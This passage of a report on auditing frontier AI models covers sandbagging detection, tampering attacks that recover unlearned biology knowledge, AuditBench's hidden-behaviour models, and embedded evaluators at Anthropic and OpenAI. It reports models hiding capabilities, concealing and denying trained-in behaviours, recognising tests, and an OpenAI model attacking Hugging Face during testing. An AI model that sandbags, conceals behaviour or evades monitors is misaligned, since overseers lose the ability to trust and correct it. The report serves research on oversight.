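Training was far better at revealing what the models could do. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full performance. However, it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training may therefore give an investigator a good idea of how dangerous a model could be, even if the investigator can't tell whether it was sandbagging.

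Taylor and colleagues caution that they tested only ten models, including five in a trial game, with one team of investigators. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to detect, because people had trained them specifically to defeat the tests.

### What altering a model reveals

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for deeper access. The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology, to an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly for four of the methods. Guessing would score about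 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested the rerouted model with prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, although tampering could recover most of it. The method that best withstood tampering damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble writing fluently.

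If anything, the comparison overstates what an ordinary API customer could achieve by prompting, because two of the five prompt attacks used the model's gradients to find their wording, which such a customer can't do. Some tampering attacks fine-tuned the models on biology papers, so the models could have relearned some answers from the papers. That probably explains little of the result, since 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods, and that is very little training for learning a subject.

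The tampering figures measure a direct risk for open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. For closed models, Che and colleagues suggest using tampering as a stress test. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more than prompt attacks, so a model that resists fine-tuning will probably also resist untried prompts. A model that fails the test may still be safe enough behind an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning.

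### When queries did better

In *AuditBench*, the most successful tools used only queries. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the models on conversations showing the behaviour and half on invented documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

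An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
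| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator began, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | No | About 35% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. One hidden behaviour shows why this worked. The model under investigation gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then test how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of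 the model and 14 of 16 on another.

More access sometimes made the agent less successful. Steering models toward honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. An investigator can in principle ignore an unhelpful tool, so extra access can't reduce what is possible to find, but it can reduce what the investigator finds in a limited time.

The 58% average also combines very different results across models. Continuing raw text succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents, which resemble raw text, but only about 31% of the time on those trained on conversations. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model that hides something without being trained to.

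Sheshadri and colleagues call the winning tools black-box, but using them takes more access than an ordinary user has. A chat website doesn't let customers write the start of the model's reply or remove the markers that separate the two speakers. The results also depend on the agent's skill. When the agent had the raw-text tool without the helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs, so a better investigator might get more from both kinds of access. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent inferred the subject of a model's fine-tuning much more accurately from the model's activations before and after training than from prompting.

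These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of behaviour. Every *AuditBench* model displayed its behaviour in reply to suitable prompts, so the investigator's main problem was thinking of the right prompt. The sandbagging models looked like weaker models unless someone supplied the password, and the best unlearned models revealed little under any prompt the researchers tried. Casper and colleagues' claim that queries miss failures is therefore well supported for abilities that training has suppressed, but much weaker for behaviour that users could encounter, which is O'Neil's concern.

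### Testing before the final version

In all of these experiments, investigators had access to a finished model. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the final version comes too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research adds that models may recognise when they are being tested.

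The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument about timing. OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing, so testing the version that customers later received couldn't have prevented it. But Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion, since it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an early pilot with such an evaluator. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about. Queries to Claude could not have tested those monitors, because customers never interact with them. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's.

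### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact sensitive information.

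OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

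These terms differ from each other and from those of an older kind of review, such as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| | Jurkovic and colleagues' review | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
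| Company's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Can redact non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can tell readers | That the company made no redactions | Whether important findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it had the most control over that review. When METR had deep access, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Evaluators who see more secrets can understandably publish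 a smaller share of what they see, but readers then have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

METR used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

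Critics say OpenAI's pilot falls well short of what Sam Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

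These restrictions matter because employees can tell an evaluator what to look for. An evaluator who doesn't know that a monitor was switched off for a week is unlikely to ask for that week's logs. Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators can disclose that it declined.

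OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

### Proposed conditions

In September, more than 100 people, including Stephen Casper, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to use evaluators whom they don't own or govern and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings, and to bring in several organisations with different expertise. It says evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments,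 and be able to speak candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff.

OpenAI's list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with that last condition. Anthropic's redactions are a less clear case, because the letter allows companies to redact evidence for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property or public safety. Those terms might have permitted most of what Anthropic removed. The signatories also want embedded evaluation to add to independent researchers' access, not replace it.

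Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessments with public reports at least every quarter. They also say that a company that refuses a request for information should have to give the evaluators a specific reason, and that serious concerns the company doesn't resolve should go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to government.

### Companies' reasons for limiting access

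Companies have several reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators working in a company's offices may come across secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Helping evaluators also takes up employees' time. A company may also worry that evaluators will find something that damages its reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. That worry is understandable, but the possibility of such findings is also a reason for outsiders to want access.

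Security concerns are strongest for the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors don't receive a copy of the real model. They get full access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and submit the tests for the company to run on the real system. A safe interface is still difficult to design, because even one that never returns the weights might return products of weights and activations from which someone could reconstruct the weights.

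On-site work is more flexible, and other industries rely on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off-site, and having them wait before joining a competitor. To save staff time, they recommend standard contracts and a designated contact at the company. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

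Evaluators also have information to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any arrangement should protect both sides, since a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly look for safeguards that would protect both evaluators and proprietary model data during remote evaluations.

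### Access and evidence

Better access doesn't guarantee better evidence, a warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In the sandbagging game, for example, investigators who could inspect and train the models still misjudged three of the five. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

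In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can yet audit, in the usual sense, the risk of losing control of AI. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public. Apollo Research sees more value in confidential review, in which a third party examines sensitive material and reports only its conclusion.

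A conclusion without its evidence is useful when experts agree on how to reach it, as in much of financial auditing, but they don't yet agree here. METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation, so Cotra has the stronger argument for now.

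Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute, and Apollo is assessing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. Evaluators can search the monitoring records for attempts, but they may find no trace of one that the monitors missed. The claim is therefore only as credible as another of the four, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.
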